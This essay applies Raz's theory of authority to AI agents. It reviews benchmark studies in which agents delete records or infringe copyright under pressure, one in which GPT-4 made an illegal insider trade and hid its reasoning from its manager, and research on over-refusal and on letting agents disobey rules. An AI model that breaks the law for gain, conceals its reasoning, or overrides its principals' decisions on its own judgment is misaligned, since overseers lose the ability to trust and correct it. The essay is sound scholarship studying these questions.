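The models may have weighed the executive's order against the rule, or they may have concluded that the executive had lifted the rule. An executive can waive a company policy but not the GDPR, so either way these models did not respond properly to the rule's source. Zhao and colleagues also describe a scale of pressure from 0 to 5, which would come close to raising the inducement step by step, but they don't report compliance at each level.

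Their results also suggest that the disposition depends on how agents are organized as well as on the model. Under heavy pressure, GPT-4o scored 72 percent as a single agent and 39 percent in a hierarchy of cooperating agents. Zhao and colleagues think that each agent in the hierarchy focused on its own small task and none considered the whole policy. A retailer that tested one agent and then deployed a team of them could be badly misled by the test.

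An agent may also break the law without considering it. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) had eleven models choose pictures for websites, T-shirts and slide decks. Half of the 200 pictures were copyrighted stock photographs, and the other half were similar public-domain pictures from the US National Park Service. An agent could tell them apart only by opening each file's metadata. Agents chose copyrighted pictures even though lawful ones were available. Models whose weights anyone can download did so more often when the user was in a hurry or told them not to worry about licences. People with no legal training did about as badly as the agents when nobody mentioned copyright, but better than the agents when both were told to respect it.

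Because the pictures were so similar, the agent gained almost nothing by infringing except the time it would have spent checking. An agent that never opens the file neither weighs the copyright notice nor excludes other reasons because of it. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) tests agents with ordinary, harmless requests in six areas of EU law. It measures how often agents break the law without being pushed, but that rate could be the same whether an agent weighs the law against other reasons or treats the law as excluding them.

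### The letter of a rule and its purpose

An agent that excludes storage costs still has to decide what counts as an order record. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) studied how models make such decisions when a rule's wording and purpose conflict. In one of their examples, a restaurant bans dogs to stop unruly pets from disturbing customers. A blind customer's well-trained guide dog violates the wording of this rule but not its purpose, while a naughty pet monkey defeats the purpose without violating the wording.

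In the first of five experiments, 115 people and four models rated whether characters in such stories had broken the rule. Both the letter and the purpose of the rule affected the judgments of the people and every model. The researchers then wrote new stories after the models' training data ended, to check that the models weren't repeating published answers. The people and all four models gave the letter slightly less weight in the new stories, which nobody had predicted. In a later experiment with newer models, the letter had roughly twice as much effect as the purpose.

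Models differ in how much weight they give to a rule's letter and its purpose. In a yes-or-no version of the test, the researchers told the models either to answer within four seconds or to reflect for fifteen, though neither instruction changed how much computing the models did. When only the letter was violated, Claude 3 Opus answered that the rule had been broken in 89 percent of the hurried cases and 98 percent of the unhurried ones. When only the purpose was violated, the figures were 18 and 24 percent. Gemini 1.5 Pro's figures were closer together, at 54 and 70 percent for the letter and 46 and 49 percent for the purpose. These models are old, but the difference matters for design. Kolt and colleagues list whether to interpret laws by wording or by purpose among the choices that developers of law-abiding AI have to make.

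Raz's theory requires applying a rule without reweighing the reasons for it. A model that relies heavily on the wording can do this, even if it also pays some attention to the rule's purpose. But Nunes and colleagues had the models judge strangers, and neither reading of the rule benefited the model or its user. An excluded reason might influence the interpretation only when the model or its user would gain more from one reading, and these experiments would not detect that.

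### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

The two dispositions are hard to tell apart partly because models don't reliably report what caused their choices. Okamoto and colleagues found that 96 percent of 6,743 violations came with an explanation that mentioned the regulation, the audit or the fine. Such explanations help an auditor find violations, but they don't show what caused them. A model that writes that the saving exceeds the expected fine may have chosen the cheap supplier for that reason. It may equally have chosen it because of the deadline and then written the most businesslike justification available.

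In *Blind Refusal*, too, the models' discussion of a rule was a poor guide to whether they helped. Grok-4 examined the rule's defects least often, in 25 percent of all its responses, but helped most often. Claude Sonnet 4.6 examined them in 71 percent of its responses but helped in 24 percent.

A model's training may have rewarded reasoning that merely looked good to a scorer. Nunes and colleagues add that models, like people, are unreliable when they explain how their own minds work. A model may also hide its reasons. Okamoto and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which GPT-4, acting as a trader, made an illegal insider trade under pressure to perform and then concealed its reasoning from its manager. The storage bill may therefore have affected a database agent's decision even if the agent's reasoning never mentions it.

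Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, could eventually help. Finding that the agent represents the size of the bill would not be enough, because Raz allowed people to think about excluded reasons. A researcher would have to alter only that representation and see whether the decision about the records changed. There is some reason to expect that a model can recognize a consideration without acting on it. Pattison and colleagues cite 2025 work showing that language models encode their assessment of harm separately from their tendency to refuse.

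But researchers still cannot fully explain how a model's components produce its behaviour, as Nunes and colleagues acknowledge. They instead use the methods psychologists use with people, which work without such an explanation or the subject's own account of its behaviour. For now, a better test is to change the agent's situation and watch what it does.

### An experiment that would separate the two dispositions

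Such a test could use the database case. The same model would receive a working copy of the retailer's records, a command that actually deletes them, and a message from the manager asking it to clear space. The experimenters would score only what happened to the records, not what the model said about them. Because mentioning a small fine can change what a model does, they would keep the wording about fines the same in every run.

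The experimenters would then vary three things independently, including the annual savings offered as an inducement (say, nothing, $500, $5,000 or $50,000) and a reason outside the statute's scope, danger to one customer (absent, moderate or grave). The statute would state that a retailer's costs are no ground for early deletion and would not mention danger, so the model wouldn't have to guess which reasons the statute excludes.

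The last is the statute's standing. In one version it is in force, in another the legislature has repealed it, and in a third a court has ruled that the agency that issued it had no power to do so. In the fourth, it is legally valid, but independent reviews have found that firms that choose their own retention periods serve their customers better than firms that follow the official ones. The fourth version is the closest to Raz's idea of a valid law without legitimate authority. It also avoids using a dictatorship, which might want the records for sinister purposes and so give the model a different reason to delete them.

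The agents should respond as follows. The last column describes an agent that never deletes anything it has once been told to keep.

| Change | Weighing agent | Excluding agent | Agent that never deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger saving, statute in force | Deletes more often | No change | No change |
| Greater danger to the customer, statute in force | Deletes her record more often | Deletes her record more often | No change |
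| Larger saving, statute repealed or beyond the agency's power | Deletes more often | Deletes more often | No change |
| Larger saving, statute valid but not legitimate | Deletes more often | Deletes more often if it judges legitimacy, otherwise no change | No change |

The repealed statute serves as a control. If a larger saving doesn't change the model's choice even when the statute has been repealed, the model either gives costs no weight or treats the figures as unreliable. Its steadiness under the valid statute is then no evidence that it treats the law as preemptive. The experimenters should also set the moderate danger separately for each model, at the level where the model favors neither option when there is no saving.

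Combining four savings, three dangers and four versions of the statute gives 48 conditions. With 25 runs per condition, a rate near 50 percent would have a margin of error of almost 20 percentage points. With 300 runs per condition, or 14,400 in all, the experiment would usually detect a difference of about 11 points between two conditions. That many runs is feasible for a simulated task that takes an agent a few minutes.

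A further set of runs could use recordings of telephone orders to check whether the saving affects how the model reads the statute. Models may also behave differently when a scenario looks like a test. Okamoto and colleagues set their experiment in an ordinary workplace chat to reduce this risk. The database experiment should do the same, with savings that a real retailer could plausibly make.

The experimenters should keep the model's written reasoning and compare it with the results. If the model regularly wrote that cost was irrelevant, but larger savings still made it delete more records, that would be evidence that its account of its own reasons is unreliable.

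## Whether the law has this authority over an AI

An AI agent might be trained to keep order records however much it could save by deleting them. The retention statute might still have no authority over it, because authority in Raz's sense depends on whether the agent has good reason to defer. Under the normal justification thesis, it has such a reason if it would comply better with the reasons that apply to it by following the law than by judging for itself.

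Raz wrote this test for people. O'Keefe and colleagues observe that modern law always addresses its commands to human beings, even when it regulates corporations, and cite a 2014 New York decision that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties. Before asking whether the law serves an AI agent's reasons well, we need to know whose reasons those are.

### Whose reasons the law would serve

If an AI has no reasons of its own, a legislature can't help it comply with them, any more than it could help a thermostat. Under the dependence thesis, authorities should base directives on reasons their subjects already have, but such an AI would have none. It would therefore have no reason to defer to the law, even though people may have excellent reasons to make it conform.

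Perhaps anything that can recognise reasons also has some, such as a moral reason not to expose a customer to violence. Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, explains that for Raz a reason can apply to someone who is unaware of it. An agent might then do less harm by following statutes than by trusting its own view of what is harmful. But legislators usually had human beings in mind. A law might limit lorry drivers to nine hours at the wheel because people get tired, which gives a computer no reason to stop. An AI driver would gain nothing by following that law unless the law also served some other purpose, such as keeping roads quiet at night. If AI systems have interests, the mismatch is worse, because legislators weren't thinking about those interests when they passed today's statutes.

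For the agents that companies now sell, the simpler assumption is that the law serves the principal's reasons. The retention statute binds the retailer, and the agent works for the retailer. The legislature should therefore base the six-year retention period on reasons that apply to retailers, including their duties to customers and tax inspectors. If the retailer would comply better with those reasons by following the statute, the agent should treat the statute as preemptive on the retailer's behalf, as a good clerk would. The argument can still apply to an AI henchman whose principal wants to break the law, because a smuggler has strong reasons not to smuggle, and customs law may serve those reasons well.

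On this answer, though, the law's authority over an AI agent depends on whom the agent works for. Raz's pharmacologist need not defer to the regulator about a familiar drug, so an agent working for the pharmacologist need not either, but the same agent should defer when it works for a patient without that expertise. The agent would have to find out how competent each client is, and clients who want an exemption have a motive to exaggerate their competence.

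The statute may also exist mainly to protect customers. Raz's account can accommodate this if the retailer, or the agent, has a duty to consider customers' interests, because those interests are then among the subject's own reasons. An army's orders may similarly rest on soldiers' duties to strangers. Without such a duty, protecting customers from the agent might still justify enacting the statute, but it would not give the agent a reason to obey it.

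Raz's two conditions for authority require neither membership in a nation nor consent. They therefore leave open the possibility that the law has authority over an AI agent, which belongs to no nation and may be unable to consent.

### When the agent knows better than the legislature

Suppose an agent answers a hundred questions about which medicines are safe to take together and gets 4 wrong, while the drug regulator gets 10 wrong. If they never err on the same question, they disagree on 14 questions and the agent is right about 10 of them. The agent would make 6 more mistakes by deferring than by judging for itself. It therefore loses its reason to defer about drug interactions, though it may still have good reason to defer about something else, such as safe driving speeds.

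A good adviser also changes the comparison for people. Himma notes that many patients with cancer or AIDS check their doctors' advice against recent research, and thinks this is sensible even if they should usually follow the advice. A retailer with a very capable agent can check a statute in the same way. The legislature then has to do better than the retailer and its agent together, or the statute may lose its authority over both.

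Even an agent with excellent judgment has reason to follow laws that coordinate what people do. If tax inspectors plan their audits around a six-year retention period, an agent that deletes records after four years leaves them without records they need, even if it is right that four years would have been a better rule.

Himma doubts that this reason has anything to do with authority. He argues that a driver on the wrong side of the road does wrong by endangering people, and that the law matters only because other drivers will follow it. Quigley (2023), in *Against Deference to Authority*, adds that a tyrant can coordinate people through fear, and that coordination benefits everyone alike, so it can't explain why authority varies from person to person. Both seem right that coordination gives each driver an ordinary first-order reason. An agent that could predict traffic perfectly might then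 see no reason to stop at a red light on an empty road. The case for excluding such calculations is that pedestrians can't see them, and can cross more confidently if the agent always stops.

Better judgment does not remove the need to settle disputes either. The builder and the homeowner might each send an AI agent that understands bathrooms better than any arbitrator. If one agent concludes that a fair price is £7,500 and the other £5,000, neither party has much reason to trust the other's agent. They still need a figure both will accept, so an arbitrator who knows less than either agent can have authority over both parties. Two copies of the same model might agree more often, although each would probably have heard only its own client's account.

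Copies of a model create a different problem when they all make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 retailers decide separately whether to keep a certain kind of record, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly deleting it. On a typical question, about 100 of them delete the records, and investigators can manage with the other 900. Now suppose all 1,000 use the same model, which is wrong 5 percent of the time but gives everyone the same answer. The average falls to 50 wrongful deletions, but on one question in twenty, all 1,000 retailers delete the records and investigators have none to use.

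A bad law can also make everyone err together. Having a law still helps, because legislatures and models are likely to make different mistakes and anyone can read a statute and campaign against it. The harm an agent does by deleting records depends on what its copies are doing, since the last surviving set is worth far more than one set among a thousand. The agent can't check its judgment by asking the copies, because their agreement may be no better evidence than a single copy's opinion. It therefore has some reason to let the statute settle the matter even where its own error rate is lower.

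### Superior judgment and the right to rule

Even if the legislature judges better than the agent, that alone doesn't give it a right to be obeyed. Himma imagines a ruler who never makes a moral mistake and orders only what morality already requires. You ought to do everything the ruler orders, but for reasons you had before the ruler spoke. If you steal, you wrong the owner, and the ruler's ban on theft adds nothing to that wrong.

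Himma also compares two imaginary countries. Coercia's officials always enact exactly what reason requires, but they regard their subjects as an inferior race and never listen to them. The subjects would overthrow the officials if they could. Consentia's elected officials are no wiser than the voters, but they ask for the voters' views before every important decision and take them seriously. If satisfying the normal justification thesis were enough for legitimacy, Coercia's government would be legitimate, and the thesis would give no grounds for calling Consentia's legitimate. The thesis would even allow Coercia to execute people for parking beside fire hydrants, since the severity of the penalty does not affect whether people should park there.

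Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, reports that Raz did not think his two conditions were always sufficient and that he allowed other moral considerations to matter. This lets Raz reject Coercia, but it leaves his theory without a complete test of legitimacy.

AI agents have no vote and nobody is obliged to hear their complaints, so their position is much like that of Coercia's subjects. If they have interests that deserve a hearing, Himma's objection counts against every existing government's authority over them. Otherwise, nobody is being ignored and that part of the objection doesn't apply. Much of the rest of the objection concerns punishment. Himma argues that parents may punish a child for disobedience because the child owes them obedience, whereas a stranger may not punish the child even for stealing from the stranger. A government that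 has developers build obedience into AI agents, and doesn't punish the agents, may not need to show that the agents owe it obedience.

Himma's argument also limits the authority an AI may claim. If an agent is right that the retention period is too long, it has one less reason to defer to the legislature, but being right doesn't entitle it to decide the matter for the retailer, the customers and the tax inspectors. Otherwise, every improvement in AI judgment would transfer some authority from parliaments to software companies' products.

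A machine is an easier case for Raz than a person is in one respect. Himma thinks that people who can get a directive's benefits by giving it great weight should do so rather than treat it as preemptive, because they then keep the freedom to act on their own judgment. That freedom is valuable to a person, but if it has no value for an AI agent, the agent loses nothing by deferring completely. Raz's independence condition, which protects decisions that people should make for themselves, is then easy to satisfy. When the agent acts for a person, that person's interest in deciding still counts.

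### Good rules and bad days

Raz expected people to defer in some areas and judge for themselves in others. Quigley argues that this doesn't fit with exclusionary reasons, because people with no expertise can still discover that a good law is wrong in a particular case.

In Quigley's main example, a government reasonably bans travel between districts during a pandemic and makes exemptions slow and hard to get. Someone has a seriously ill relative who lives a few streets away, across a district boundary, and isn't receiving proper care. The person knows nothing about epidemiology and accepts that the government does. But they know where the relative lives and how ill the relative is, and the government had no special knowledge that would justify keeping these two people apart. Quigley calls this "accidental expertise".

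Raz can't easily reply that the relative's illness is outside the ban's scope, because the government created a system of exemptions and so presumably considered medical needs. He also can't say that a law lacks authority whenever there is good reason to break it, because he held that even legitimate authorities make mistakes and that people should normally follow them anyway. Quigley argues that people can't identify in advance the areas where they should defer. To find out whether the law binds them today, they have to consider the reasons it was supposed to exclude.

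Raz's distinction between clear mistakes and great ones helps only at the extremes. Quigley calls many errors merely "suspicious", meaning they are troubling enough to deserve thought but not obvious enough to settle without it. Early in 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention advised most people against masks even though it wanted to save them for medical staff. An academic with no medical training pointed out the inconsistency in a newspaper, and the agency soon changed its advice. In the meantime, someone with a weak immune system might reasonably have worked out alone whether to wear a mask.

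In such cases Quigley would let people disobey if they were confident enough, perhaps more than 75 percent sure rather than 51 percent. Raz had argued that leaning towards an authority is worse than deferring to it completely, but he assumed the subject had no further information, and someone who knows about the relative does.

Quigley proposes replacing exclusionary reasons with a habit of obedience. A cowboy lets the herd follow a familiar path and steps in only if something frightens the cattle. Similarly, a person with a good habit obeys most laws automatically until something surprising happens, and then considers every reason, excluding none.

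Habits seem natural for an AI agent, since training already produces automatic dispositions, but they save it less effort because it can reason so quickly. Quigley describes an employee who has a rule against leaving work early and, while discussing the rule over lunch, realises that today would be an ideal day to leave early. It would be odd for the employee to stay on the ground that thinking about it takes too long, having already thought about it. An AI agent that has written a long analysis of the storage bill has also already done the thinking. If it should still exclude the bill, the reason must be that its analysis is unreliable or that other people need it to be predictable.

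The larger danger for an agent is that a dishonest manager can interrupt the habit by inventing a surprise. On Quigley's account, an agent that believed the story would again weigh the storage bill along with everything else. A designer could instead have a surprise prompt the agent to consider the new danger or ask a human, while still excluding storage costs. This would make the agent harder to manipulate but less flexible than Quigley wants.

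### Whether a model could know that a law is legitimate

In the 2006 article, Raz added that someone can be an authority only if their subjects can *know* that the conditions for legitimacy hold. Otherwise people would obey the right authority only by luck. He asked for reasonable inquiry, not certainty, and for more effort when more is at stake. Placani gives three reasons to doubt that subjects can meet this requirement, and they affect machines differently.

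Believing something is different from acting as if it were true. Placani cites Bratman's example of someone who believes that a tall ladder is stable but won't rely on it until they have checked. Placani argues that the normal justification thesis shows only that people should treat an authority as legitimate, not that it is legitimate. That argument is hard to accept if, as Raz thought, meeting the thesis's conditions is normally what makes an authority legitimate. For an AI agent, the distinction between belief and action may hardly matter. A retailer needs the agent to act as if the statute is binding whenever it is, whether or not anything in the model counts as a belief.

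Placani also points out that people may be unable to compare the value of getting a decision right with the value of making it themselves. Raz admitted that in such cases the question of authority has no definite answer. An agent with no interest in deciding for itself avoids this problem in its own decisions, but still faces it when advising a parent about a school.

The most serious doubt is that Raz never fully explained what "right reason" requires, so people with different values may disagree about whether an authority helps anyone conform to it better. This can be roughly checked for an authority on medicines, because patients given dangerous combinations become ill. It is much harder to check for a statute that balances customers' privacy against the needs of tax inspectors. An AI might read every published review of the statute and still have to decide how much weight to give privacy.

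The thesis is also comparative, so the agent must know its own error rate as well as the legislature's. A model working on a single task may never learn how its earlier decisions turned out. It may also be unable to tell whether a court ruling that a manager pasted into the conversation is real. The developer is better placed because it can test the model on thousands of cases and compare the model's answers with what the law requires. The developer or a public body could therefore make this comparison in advance and tell the model where to defer, much as patients learn from others which doctors to trust. That would be a reasonable way to meet Raz's requirement, but the model would then depend on its informant's honesty.

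### Obeying, judging and disobeying

People can have good reasons to build an AI that obeys the law even if the AI itself has no reason to obey, so what a designer should want from an agent is a separate question from whether the law has authority over it. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents in high-stakes roles to "rigorously comply" with core legal requirements. Moore holds that lawmakers care about what people do, not why they do it.

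In a passage that Himma quotes, Raz accepted that what matters to those in authority is "not what the subject thinks but how he acts". Himma defends a similar view of morality in general, arguing that a parent can have a duty to care for a child but not a duty to feel love, because nobody can produce a feeling at will. If this view is right, an agent that keeps the records for a poor reason has still done everything the statute requires.

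A designer still has to consider the agent's reasons. Courts judge conduct that has already happened, while the designer has to predict conduct in situations that no test included. An agent that keeps records because storage is cheap acts the same today as one that keeps them because of the statute, but the two will act differently when the price rises. This may be why O'Keefe and colleagues also want agents to be strongly motivated to obey the law, although their main concern is illegal actions.

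Pattison and colleagues found that models refuse most requests for help with evading defective rules. They want models to judge whether a rule deserves compliance, and they describe the alternative as treating rule-following as an end in itself. They also worry about a gradual social harm. People used to share advice about unfair landlords and absurd regulations on public forums, where others could find it. If they now ask a chatbot privately and it refuses, they get no help and the public stock of advice stops growing. Pattison and colleagues tested only injustices that a moderate, impartial person would recognise at once, so their results don't show how well models would judge rules that reasonable people dispute.

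Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, go further and argue that an intelligent agent should be *able* to disobey, because nobody can write rules that fit every situation and disobedience can reveal that a rule has stopped serving its purpose. They also warn against replacing norms with technical blocks as life moves online, since people who can't break a rule may lose basic rights.

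| Kind | Example | What the violator wants | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | To go unnoticed, or to gain more than the fine costs | Penalise it and check whether monitoring works |
| Exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical care | To have the penalty waived | Record the violation and waive the penalty |
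| Civil disobedience | Users post banned images, such as breast self-examinations, to change a platform's policy | To be seen, and to get the rule changed | Penalise it and record the protest for a review of the rule |
| Trolling | A car always speeds to show that its rich owner can afford the fines | To be seen and penalised | Penalise it and disregard it when reviewing the rule |

An institution would sort violations into these kinds after the event, using the agent's explanation and other evidence. If it couldn't confirm an excuse or justification, it would by default classify the case as direct disobedience. Slavkovik and colleagues propose this design but have not tested it on real agents.

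Their agent decides whether to disobey by weighing reasons. In a worked example, it considers whether to post banned images openly. The reasons against obeying the ban have a total force of 5, and the reasons for obeying it total 4, including 2 from the risk of losing the account, so the agent must reject obedience. If the platform made the penalty harsh enough to raise that 2 to 3, the totals would be equal and obedience would become acceptable. This agent can therefore end up obeying a bad rule because the penalty is large, or disobeying a good one because the penalty is small. Raz's subject would ask instead whether the platform had authority over the matter.

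### Who should decide, and what mistakes cost

These proposals conflict less than they seem. O'Keefe and colleagues are mainly concerned with core criminal and constitutional law, while many of Pattison and colleagues' cases involve landlords, employers and clubs. The same agent could help a tenant get around a pointless rule about curtains and refuse to help a warden forge a doctor's note. The taxi with the sick passenger may not be breaking the law if the law recognises necessity.

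The main disagreement is about who should decide that a valid law lacks authority. O'Keefe and colleagues would leave changes in the law to legislatures and disputes about it to courts. Pattison and colleagues would leave the decision to the model when a user asks it for help. Slavkovik and colleagues would let the agent act first and have an institution judge it afterwards. They assume for simplicity that the institution is infallible, though they say that in practice agents should be able to contest its decisions. Raz's theory doesn't determine which arrangement is right. An agent can be wrong about whether a law has authority over it, so a designer could accept Raz's account of legitimacy and still not trust an agent to apply it.

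Whether to let an agent act on its own judgment about a law's authority should depend partly on how often it would be wrong. Suppose that in 1,000 cases where the agent might question a law, the law lacks authority in 10. The agent recognises 9 of these but also wrongly rejects the law in 2 percent of the other 990 cases, or about 20. Letting it act on its judgment prevents 9 acts of needless obedience but causes about 20 acts of wrongful disobedience. This is worthwhile only if needless obedience is more than about twice as harmful as wrongful disobedience. If people who want the law broken deceive the agent often enough to raise the 2 percent error rate to 10 percent, it wrongly rejects the law in 99 cases, and needless obedience would have to be more than 11 times as harmful.

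Suppose instead that the government is much worse, and the law lacks authority in 300 of the 1,000 cases. An agent with the original error rates then rightly rejects 270 laws and wrongly rejects 14, so letting it judge is better unless wrongful disobedience does more than 19 times as much harm as wrongful obedience. A journalist under an authoritarian censor, one of the users in Pattison and colleagues' cases, has good reason to want an AI that can tell which laws have authority. But a developer that ships a model that obeys the law in one country and a model that questions it in another has decided which governments deserve obedience.

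O'Keefe and colleagues fear that a government staffed by AI henchmen would become a tyranny because no official would refuse an illegal order. Law-following AI would remove that danger, but not the danger from wicked orders that are legal. Human officials have sometimes refused such orders too, or carried them out slowly and badly. Thousands of identical AI agents might all enforce a monstrous statute at once, or all stop enforcing a good tax law because they wrongly concluded that it was illegitimate.

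An agent can make either mistake less harmful by refusing openly without breaking the law. It could decline to enforce the monstrous statute, say why, and leave the decision to a person who can overrule or replace the agent. As in civil disobedience, the agent acts publicly and accepts the consequences, but it doesn't go on to free the prisoners or destroy the files. If it has misjudged the law, someone can correct it before much harm is done. Open refusal works less well when a few minutes' delay would be disastrous, and it gives no protection if the person who can replace the agent wants the statute enforced.
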